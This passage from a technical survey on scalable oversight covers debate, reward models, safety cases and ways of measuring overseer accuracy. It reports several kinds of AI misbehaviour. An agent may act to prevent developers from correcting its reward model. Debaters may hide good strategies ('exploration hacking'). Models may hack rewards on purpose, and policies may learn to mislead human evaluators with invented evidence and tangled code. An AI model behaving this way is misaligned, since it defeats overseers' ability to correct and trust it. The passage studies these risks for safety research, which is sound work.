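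For tasks without known answers, careful human judgments would have to replace the true answers used in that experiment. In the running example, judging 1% of 500,000 outputs with a critic's help would take about 1,700 hours, a quarter of the labeling budget. Unlike true answers, these judgments would miss any flaw that both the person and the critic overlooked.

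## Setting the query rate when a single mistake is costly

Judging 1% of a policy's outputs may be enough to stop bad behavior that the policy keeps repeating, but it gives little protection against a harmful action that the policy takes only once. Overseers of an AI agent that moves money or changes running software therefore have two reasons to judge an action. They can use the judgment to train the reward model and the policy, or to stop the action before it does harm.

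Queries made for learning become less valuable as the reward model improves, so developers can make fewer of them over time. A query made to prevent harm is worth its cost whenever

$$q\,h\,L > c$$

where $q$ is the probability that the action is harmful, $h$ the chance that the overseer notices, $L$ the loss if nobody does, and $c$ the cost of the check. Suppose a 20-minute check costs 30 dollars and overseers notice 80% of harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 would cause a loss of a million dollars, each check saves 80 dollars on average. Overseers should then check every action, although 9,999 checks in 10,000 will find nothing and teach the reward model very little. If the loss were only 10,000 dollars, a check would save 80 cents.

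Random sampling can't show that such rare failures are absent. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 100,000 is harmful, overseers would have to check about 300,000 random actions and find none harmful. At 20 minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, 15 times the labeling budget in the running example.

According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a limited amount of resource-intensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures, especially in situations unlike training. It recommends allowing low-consequence actions with little review and examining consequential, hard-to-judge ones before the agent takes them. A lightweight monitor can screen everything and pass suspicious cases to better overseers, but it has to be most reliable in unfamiliar situations. Standard methods for choosing informative examples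 to label may not help, because they often miss the cases an adversary would exploit.

### Low-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano has described a "low-stakes" setting in which developers can correct errors after they happen. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use it as the basis of a safety argument. Stakes are low if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior over a long period counts. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let $k$ be the latency, the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on a given one. The goal is to keep the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with a policy that does what its designers intend, within a constant times

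$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

The argument begins by splitting the total loss into single decisions. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value if the policy outputs $y$ at step $t$ and the intended policy makes every later decision. If $y_t$ is the actual output and $y_t^{*}$ the intended one, then $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^{*}) = U_t(y_t)$, because both describe a policy that behaves as intended from step $t+1$ onward. The intermediate values cancel, and the total loss is

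$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^{*}) - U_t(y_t)\big]$$

Each term in the sum is at most $\rho$, so training only has to make the terms small on average. For convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, ordinary gradient descent keeps the sum within a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero. The argument still holds when new kinds of input appear, because the developer retrains on whatever arrives. The policy may do badly for a while after each change, but the loss during that period is small because the stakes are low.

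Fast retraining matters a great deal. If $\rho$ is one dollar and the latency $k$ is 1,000, the bound on the average loss, ignoring constants, is one dollar after a million decisions and ten cents after 100 million. Halving the latency would give the same bound after a quarter as many decisions. An agent that makes a million decisions a day and retrains weekly can make seven million before a correction arrives. The argument also requires that AI systems cannot corrupt the training process or seize resources in that time.

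It further assumes that the training objective is right. Buhl and colleagues allow for a share $\varepsilon'$ of errors that training leaves in place, which changes the bound to

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon'\,T$$

The added term contributes $\rho\,\varepsilon'$ per decision no matter how long the policy trains. Retraining therefore doesn't replace critics or debate, because thousands of small decisions that overseers cannot understand can gradually make a situation worse.

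The mathematical guarantee does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In the repeated-labeling experiments described earlier, policies did improve with labels on their newer outputs, which is broadly consistent with the theory. But none of those experiments measured whether the total loss grows as slowly as the bound requires.

### A harmful plan that no label can precede

An agent that can plan may defeat continued labeling even under generous assumptions. Suppose the overseer's labels are perfect but expensive, and the developer trains the reward model in parallel with the agent. Suppose also that the agent's only goal is a high score from the reward model, which makes mistakes only in unfamiliar situations.

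New labels normally correct such mistakes after the policy has begun to exploit them, as in the earlier example of invented sources. But a planning agent can use its knowledge of the world to predict the results of actions it has not tried. It might find a plan that the reward model greatly overrates, and carrying out that plan even once could cause irreversible harm before a new label corrects the mistake.

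An agent with access to the reward model's weights could search for the situation with the highest score and then work out how to bring it about. That situation may not resemble anything people want. When researchers search for the image that a classifier scores highest as a Dalmatian, the result isn't a picture of a dog. The agent might also predict that developers will correct the reward model once they see the plan. If the correction would lower the agent's future score under the current reward model, the agent has an incentive to prevent it.

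Some evidence supports the assumption about planning. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that earlier systems mostly found reward hacks through random exploration, while recent models often reason about how they are being evaluated and deliberately take unintended actions to score well. Many of these hacks involve several steps. These findings make the argument more plausible, but they are not evidence that a model has found a catastrophic plan and succeeded at the first attempt.

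### Testing the proposed safeguards

A developer could penalize outcomes unlike any in the training data, since recognizing that an outcome is strange is easier than scoring it correctly. But the agent then has an incentive to find harmful outcomes that the detector does not flag as unusual. The penalty also discourages good outcomes that nobody has seen before, such as a new kind of medicine, and could reward an agent for keeping the world from changing. Sending unfamiliar plans to an overseer before the agent acts would avoid penalizing good ideas, but it would require more queries.

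Another proposal is to train several reward models and have the agent maximize the lowest of their scores. If each of five models overrates a harmful plan one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all five will overrate only one such plan in 100,000. An agent that considers a million harmful plans will find about ten that all five overrate. If the models all make the same errors, it will find about 100,000. Ensembles missed shared errors in the experiments described earlier, but none of those experiments involved agents planning irreversible actions.

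The developer could also keep the agent close to a trusted policy. A KL penalty may not be enough, because a very rare output can become far more common with only a small increase in KL divergence, as the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors showed. Best-of-$n$ sampling gives a firmer limit, because it makes any output at most $n$ times as likely. With 16 samples from the trusted policy per decision, a plan with a probability of one in a billion would have at most a 1.6% chance of occurring over a million decisions. This protection depends on the trusted policy almost never proposing the harmful plan. It also limits how often the agent can find good solutions that the trusted policy would rarely try.

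One optimistic reply is that a fragile reward model mainly means developers need more labels. This is convincing for ordinary overoptimization, but it depends on exploitation of the reward model doing no lasting harm. The reasoning is that each batch of labels lets the developer optimize a little further, so the reward model never has to withstand unlimited optimization, and only the resulting policy matters. If the policy exploits a mistake along the way, it will usually just be less useful, and companies have a commercial reason to fix that.

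Even when the stakes are low, new labels may not arrive fast enough. A policy that must learn skills its starting model lacks may need much more reinforcement learning, which gives it more chances to exploit the reward model between rounds of labeling. Once training has rewarded a harmful behavior, later corrections might remove it or teach the policy to hide it better.

Developers could reduce this danger by returning to the last good version of the policy, as described earlier, every time the policy exploits the reward model. The number of extra labels this requires would measure the burden of the reward model's fragility. But this works only if developers have somewhere to let the policy try its exploits without doing damage.

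Another reply is that the policy and the reward model are one AI system, and that the failure comes from how that system generalized. The harmful plan is just as dangerous under that description.

### Asking before acting

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyze how often an agent must consult a mentor when mistakes are irreparable. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, whose choice it then follows. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, assuming that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product

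$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

An agent that is safe 99.9% of the time at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. An agent whose mistakes grow with $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ decisions meets the low-stakes standard, even though it makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions. Plaut and colleagues instead require the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps to approach the mentor's.

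An agent whose query rate falls toward zero is provably nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. However, both the query rate and the added risk can fall toward zero as the number of steps grows if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an ordinary online learning algorithm could learn.

Their result depends on being able to apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, they assume

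$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. Borrowing the mentor's action from a nearby situation $x'$ then adds little risk. The assumption fails if a disastrous plan looks almost identical to a safe one in the features that measure distance.

The theorem also describes an algorithm that asks the overseer when it should, but an agent that pursues a reward model's score may avoid asking if it expects a refusal. Developers should therefore enforce the check outside the agent, for example with software that blocks irreversible actions until an overseer approves them. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits, because a self-driving car can't stop steering until it gets an answer.

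Suppose an agent takes 500,000 actions, of which 5,000 are irreversible, and one irreversible action in 10,000 is catastrophic. Without checks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39%. Checking all 5,000 for 20 minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, a quarter of the running example's budget. If overseers catch 90% of the catastrophic actions, the risk falls to 5%. But if the software flags only four-fifths of the irreversible actions for checking, the risk is 13%. Labeling more of the harmless actions would not directly reduce this risk.

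### Online training in a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the datacenter.

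The argument depends on four claims:

- Debate training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
- At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
- During deployment, online training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
- An error rate of $\varepsilon$ is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

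The agent may meet new kinds of tasks, or it may have behaved honestly only because it was in training, so online training has to control the error rate during deployment. The developer uses debates to evaluate every answer and action, and retrains the agent on these debates every $k$ steps with the same reward as before.

A small increase in the error rate can make sabotage much more likely. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions and successful sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million at an error rate of 1% and about even at 3%. Errors may also cluster. An agent with an average error rate of 1% over 30 runs could make 300 errors in one run and none in the other 29. The developer therefore has to retrain within a run, before enough bad actions accumulate. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if the agent had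 chosen it to do maximum harm.

Evaluating every action is practical because a model that simulates human judgment decides the debates. The safety case must therefore limit the errors in the reward that come from people's own systematic mistakes and from the simulator's mistakes in predicting their judgments. In an online discussion, the sketch's first author, posting as Marie_DB, suggested that developers could also keep training the simulated judges during deployment. She agreed that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the sketch.

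The equilibrium claim requires the debaters to explore. A model might avoid a highly rewarded strategy so that training cannot reinforce it, a behavior called exploration hacking. For example, a debater could withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning it. Rewards would stop rising, and training would appear complete. Buhl and colleagues therefore require evidence that the model is not missing substantial reward, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust evidence of this. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing well.

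More exploration helps only if the reward is reliable. If the simulated judge overrates a harmful action, exploration makes the agent more likely to find it. The planning argument and the safety case thus both depend on the reward remaining accurate on outputs nobody has judged.

The sketch doesn't cover high-stakes uses, where a few errors could be disastrous before retraining takes effect. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many candidate actions and applying debate to them before the agent takes one. This might keep the error rate down, but they say it would only partly address the risk of a single serious error. They report no experiments and do not think current techniques can support a strong argument. The debate experiments on math problems show that a critic can keep a judge reliable for longer during training, but did not test online training during deployment or whether the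 models were withholding good strategies.

### Learning the right answers through debate

Theoretical work on debate has mostly been about whether a judge can verify an answer when both debaters play well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study whether the debaters learn to give correct answers. In their model, a Proposer answers each question and defends the answer against a Responder. The debaters' only feedback is the judge's verdict. They never see the true answer, and they don't know in advance which arguments will convince the judge.

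Even when the judge follows its rules perfectly, a debater can win debates without learning the truth. In one example, the same question comes up every round, with two possible answers, and the Proposer can choose between a decisive argument and a weak one. The judge always picks the correct answer after the decisive argument, but accepts whichever answer the Responder names after the weak one. The Proposer doesn't know which argument is decisive, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them as long as it wins.

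If the Responder always names the Proposer's own answer, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument will win every round. The Proposer starts this way with probability one-quarter, so the expected number of mistakes over $T$ rounds is at least $T/4$. Still, this Responder is optimal for minimizing worst-case losses, because no reply can beat the decisive argument. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only losses in rounds that the Responder could have won. The best strategy is then to always name the other answer, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

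This change does not always make competition work. In another of their examples, competing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues define the "debate learning dimension" as the largest number of mistakes that a sequence of questions and verdicts can force on cooperating debaters that don't use randomness. But cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth. Developers use competition because they cannot assume that models share this goal, and they cannot reward models for avoiding mistakes that nobody can observe.

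A few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. Let $k$ now be the number of rounds in which the judge errs, rather than latency. On some problems with debate learning dimension $d$, the debaters must make a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each prediction, the number is at most about $k + \sqrt{kL} + L$, where $L$ is the comparable dimension. With 100 errors in 10,000 rounds and both dimensions equal to 20, this is about 165 mistakes, compared with 2,000 for debate, ignoring constants. A judge that is wrong 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong 20% of the time.

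Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Theoretical work by Lechner and colleagues gives a reason to test that expectation. In one example with randomly placed errors, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average with a perfect judge, but at least 1.5 mistakes per judging error with an imperfect one. Lechner and colleagues designed these problems to be difficult and ran no experiments, so we don't know whether language models trained through debate are this sensitive to a judge's errors.

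## Measuring success by judge accuracy and by the trained policy

A judge's accuracy is an incomplete measure of an oversight method if a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes in the models trained on them. Researchers still rely on it because it is easy to measure. They take a fixed set of outputs whose quality they know, have the judge assess them with and without help, and count the correct verdicts. Alternatively, they can train a policy on the verdicts and measure the true reward of its outputs.

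Let $J$ be 1 if the overseer accepts an output and 0 otherwise, and let $r^{*}$ be 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. For a fixed set $D$, the two measures are

$$P_{y\sim D}\big[J(x,y)=r^{*}(x,y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_J}\big[r^{*}(x,y)\big]$$

where $\pi_J$ is the policy trained on the overseer's verdicts. The outputs in $D$ stay the same whichever overseer judges them. Training, by contrast, makes the outputs that $J$ accepts more common, including those it accepts by mistake.

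### Sandwiching

Both measures need someone who knows the right answer, but scalable oversight is meant for outputs that nobody can judge unaided. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to make the model perform well without expert help. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts compare the result with a model trained under expert supervision. If the result falls short, the researchers improve the oversight method and try again, until they have one they would trust without experts to check it.

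In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler version. They replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions with known answers, and participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not train it. One task used MMLU, which contains exam questions on specialized subjects. The other used QuALITY, which contains questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and gave participants at most five minutes per question.

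| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with an unreliable model did better than either did alone. The human figures come from four people per task and 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person on each task who had beaten the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. Even with that feedback, the group vote was right on only 81% of the MMLU questions where its confidence was at the top of the scale.

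Cotra's full design includes the second measure, because the non-experts end up with a trained model. The 2022 experiment stopped at the labels.

### Debates over assigned answers

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed QuALITY stories to two debaters but hid them from the judge. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time while the judge asks questions.

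| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also used best-of-n sampling and rounds of revision to make the arguments more persuasive. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This was an early hint of what training might do, since training also favors whatever persuades the judge. But the researchers assigned the answers that the models argued for, so the experiment could not show whether a model's own answers would improve.

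Much of debate's benefit came from hiding the source text from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model calls. Debate again helped when the judge could not see the source text. On mathematics, science and logic questions, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

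Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen. On the text-only tasks without a hidden source, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time, and judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A judge that always agreed with this consultant would be 84% accurate, but its verdicts would be useless for training because every answer would earn the same reward. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices, though they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

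The newest evidence on human judges also concerns fixed answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setup, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant.

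An accuracy of 57.6% is a large improvement, but the labels are still very noisy, since random guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. If the errors were random, a developer would need about 43 such labels to match one error-free label on a close pair, but more labels would not help if the errors came from shared false beliefs.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Reward labeling usually involves answers the policy wrote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested this case with 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A stronger model, the proposer, solved each problem. A critic running on the same model decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. A weaker judge read the exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer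 defended its solution without a critic.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. As with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a judge cannot raise it simply by accepting everything. If a judge correctly places $h_1$ answers in the "correct" class and $h_0$ in the "wrong" class, and makes $m$ mistakes in all, its macro-F1 is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2h_1}{2h_1+m}+\frac{2h_0}{2h_0+m}\right)$$

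A judge that accepts every answer when three-quarters of them are correct scores only 0.43.

The table shows the gain from a full debate compared with the proposer's one-sided defense. The last two columns come from a simpler comparison, in which the judge saw the answer either alone or with the critic's opening argument.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Change in correct answers accepted (points) | Change in wrong answers accepted (points) |
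|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

Debate clearly helped three pairings and made no significant difference to the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge's performance without a critic improved, and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points. The two logic results have wide error ranges, about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Opus.

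Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In full debates, the three successful judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers than they did after a one-sided defense, and rejected about as many correct ones. Opus 4.5 was partly an exception, because it rejected too many correct solutions when it saw only an answer, and the critic's opening mainly led it to accept more of them.

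A critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings that did not benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at this. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true in all five pairings. The judge also had to check the critic's claims. A review of transcripts found that the successful judges worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, and the smallest Qwen judge showed a similar drop. These two judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

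A critic helps less when the judge is stronger. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model used for the debaters, macro-F1 without a critic rose from 0.69 to 0.81. Macro-F1 with debate was about 0.84 for both judges, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Having two independent proposers each defend their own solution did not produce the same benefit as a critic, so the extra text alone does not explain the gain.

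Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so it is unclear whether the failure of just one would prevent a gain. The critic was also free to agree, and in the successful pairings, judges who saw its view were about as accurate as the critic itself. A critic rewarded for winning has little reason to stay that informative. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the trained critic attacked almost every solution.

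### What false approvals and false rejections teach

Training depends on the difference between the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the judge's mistakes fall evenly within each group, accepting ten percentage points more of the wrong answers does as much damage as rejecting ten points more of the correct ones. In the table above, the critic's opening widened this difference by 37, 33 and 25 points in the three successful pairings and changed it by only about four points in the others.

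Real mistakes cluster in particular kinds of answers, and then the two errors have different effects. Suppose that 30% of a policy's answers are correct and conventional, 30% are correct but unusual, 30% are obviously wrong, and 10% are wrong but persuasive. One judge makes no mistake except to reject the unusual correct answers. Another makes no mistake except to accept the persuasive wrong ones. Under very strong optimization, the exact solution of the RLHF objective keeps only the accepted answers, in their original proportions:

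| | Rejects unusual correct answers | Accepts persuasive wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy before training | 70% | 90% |
| Correct answers before training | 60% | 60% |
| Correct answers after training | 100% | 86% |

The less accurate judge produces the better policy. If a judge approves a type of wrong answer, the policy can keep giving it, whereas rejecting a correct answer pushes the policy toward other answers, some of which are also correct. The 86% would be even lower if the judge scored the persuasive answers slightly higher than correct ones, as in the earlier math example.

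*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes a similar point, but it understates the harm of false rejections by describing them only as withholding reward from good answers. Reinforcement learning also makes rejected answers less common, so the policy in the example stops giving unusual correct answers. On a hard problem with no conventional solution, it would then have no correct answers to learn from.

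### A policy that learned to mislead its evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately people judged a policy's outputs before and after it was trained on an imitation of their judgments. One policy answered QuALITY questions by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs for the APPS set of difficult coding problems. Both started from models with about 7 billion parameters.

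For the reading questions, the researchers tried two learned reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for coding. Because people checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, the researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

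Thirty-five people judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs, with 250 questions for each task. Evaluators had three minutes for a reading question, with the text in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
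|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely changed, but a developer who relied on human approval would have reported clear progress in all three cases. For the first reading policy, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

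The trained policies made their mistakes harder to see. On reading questions, they selected misleading quotations or invented convincing evidence, and they argued more consistently for wrong answers. The coding policy wrote tangled programs with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained policy's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator could easily see that it was wrong.

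Less careful evaluation does not explain the change. When checking programs, people spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup. The researchers also compared false approvals only on questions that both versions of the policy answered wrongly, so a different mix of right and wrong answers could not have caused the rise. When they trained policies on the true reward instead, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

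The evaluators worked under short time limits and without a critic, so the size of the effect may be different with better oversight. But the experiment shows that an overseer's accuracy depends on the policy being judged. A test on the starting policy's outputs would have put the programming evaluators' accuracy at 69%, but it was 54% on the trained policy's outputs, even though the evaluators hadn't changed. Liu and colleagues later saw a language-model overseer fail in a similar way when a policy learned to persuade it.

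### Best-of-n as a substitute for training

Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiments, described earlier, fall between a fixed test and a training run, because they measure how accurate the selected answers are. In some versions, the group also sampled rebuttals of each critique. The score for each complete exchange was the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct.

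One set of samples was enough to calculate results for many strengths of optimization, as with the estimator that Coste and colleagues used. The calculation first scores each solution by averaging over the critic's choices, which favor critiques that lower the judge's score. It then selects among the solutions.

The effect depended on the task. Selecting coding answers by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. On puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Rebuttals helped on coding and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. On the proofs, letting the solver think at greater length was also a better use of text than adding a debate, but this was not true of the other two tasks.

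The group points out that a policy can improve even if its judge does not become more accurate. Researchers who measure only judge accuracy could therefore reject a method that would have trained a better policy.

Because the method treats each question separately, it cannot discover a trick that works on almost all of them. The judge also had to answer in a single word so that the group could read its probabilities, and the debaters could not reason privately before writing. A full tree with rebuttals took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question, plus $3 for the judge. Without rebuttals, it would take about a twentieth as many calls.

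### What each measure costs and what it can miss

| Measure | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy on fixed outputs | One judgment per output, plus known answers | Mistakes that become common only through training |
| Accuracy of best-of-n selections | Many samples per question, plus known answers | Tricks that carry over between questions |
| True reward of trained policies | Several training runs per method, plus known answers | The cause of a failure, and problems on other kinds of task |
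| Overseers' approval of trained policies | Training runs and overseer time | Any flaw the overseer cannot see |

Comparing trained policies takes large samples because the differences between them are often small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a policy that is right 75% of the time and one that is right 73% of the time, researchers need about 7,500 answers from each. Automatic tests can easily grade that many. If experts needed two hours to grade each answer, they would spend 15,000 hours per policy, more than twice the labeling budget in the running example. Differences between training runs add uncertainty, so each method needs more than one run.

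Where no ground truth exists, a developer can add tasks with checkable answers to the training mixture. The policy trains on the overseer's verdicts for all tasks, and the developer uses the true answers only to measure the result. But an overseer who judges programs reliably may do worse on research plans. The developer can test for this by having experts examine a few hundred open-ended outputs with far more time than the overseer had. QuALITY's answers came from several readers with no time limit, so researchers can use them to test people who have only a few minutes.

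Testing overseers on planted mistakes takes fewer resources, but policies learn different kinds of mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly recognized flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than guessing on a policy that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training. Similarly, an overseer who finds every planted bug may miss the bugs that training selected because overseers miss them.

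### A measurement protocol

Combining the two measures shows both whether a policy improved and whether its overseer could still judge it accurately. Arnesen and colleagues did part of this in the study described earlier, testing judges on debates from successive stages of training, using 433 questions. The first version of the debater won 31% of rounds against the others, and the last won 67%. But the debaters defended assigned answers, so the test did not measure the policy's own accuracy.

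The three-layer experiment proposed earlier would score a policy's own outputs at intervals. A comparison of two oversight methods could extend it as follows:

1. Choose training tasks that include a subset with checkable answers. Keep those answers out of the labels, the reward model and every decision about training.
2. Give each method the same total budget, counting overseers' time, critics, debates and any training of the critic.
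3. Train several policies with each method, with equal effort spent on tuning.
4. Save each policy at the start and at four or more later points.
5. At each point, collect new outputs on the same held-out questions and have the overseer judge them as in training. On the checkable subset, record the true reward and the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the overseer accepts.
6. Have experts with more time judge a small sample of the other outputs from the first and last points.

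An equal budget matters because assistance takes time that could have been used to produce more labels. In the running example, an unaided overseer can produce 80,000 labels in the time an assisted one needs for 20,000, so giving both 20,000 labels would hide the critic's main drawback, which is that each label takes four times as long. A method that uses AI debates should likewise be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount of computation for a larger judge or longer reasoning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, upgrading the judge removed most of debate's advantage for one pairing.

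Plain accuracy can mislead, which is why it helps to record both acceptance rates. If a policy improves from 50% to 90% correct, the accuracy of an overseer who accepts everything rises by the same amount. Using the same questions throughout also lets researchers compare false approvals on questions that the policy still gets wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

Having the overseer judge 200 outputs at each of five points, at 20 minutes each, takes 333 hours for one policy, or only 5% of the labeling budget. If half the outputs are wrong, the 100 wrong outputs at each point are about enough to detect the 18-point rise in false approvals that Wen and colleagues found in programming. Detecting a seven-point change, similar to the smallest of the debate gains, would take more than 600 wrong outputs at each point. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore have the overseer judge more outputs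 from the first and last points and fewer from the middle.

The results should include each policy's true reward at its peak, at the end of training, and at the point where the developer would have stopped without knowing the true answers. The last figure is closest to what the method would deliver in practice. Two methods can have similar peaks but very different final rewards, as training with and without a critic did on the math problems.
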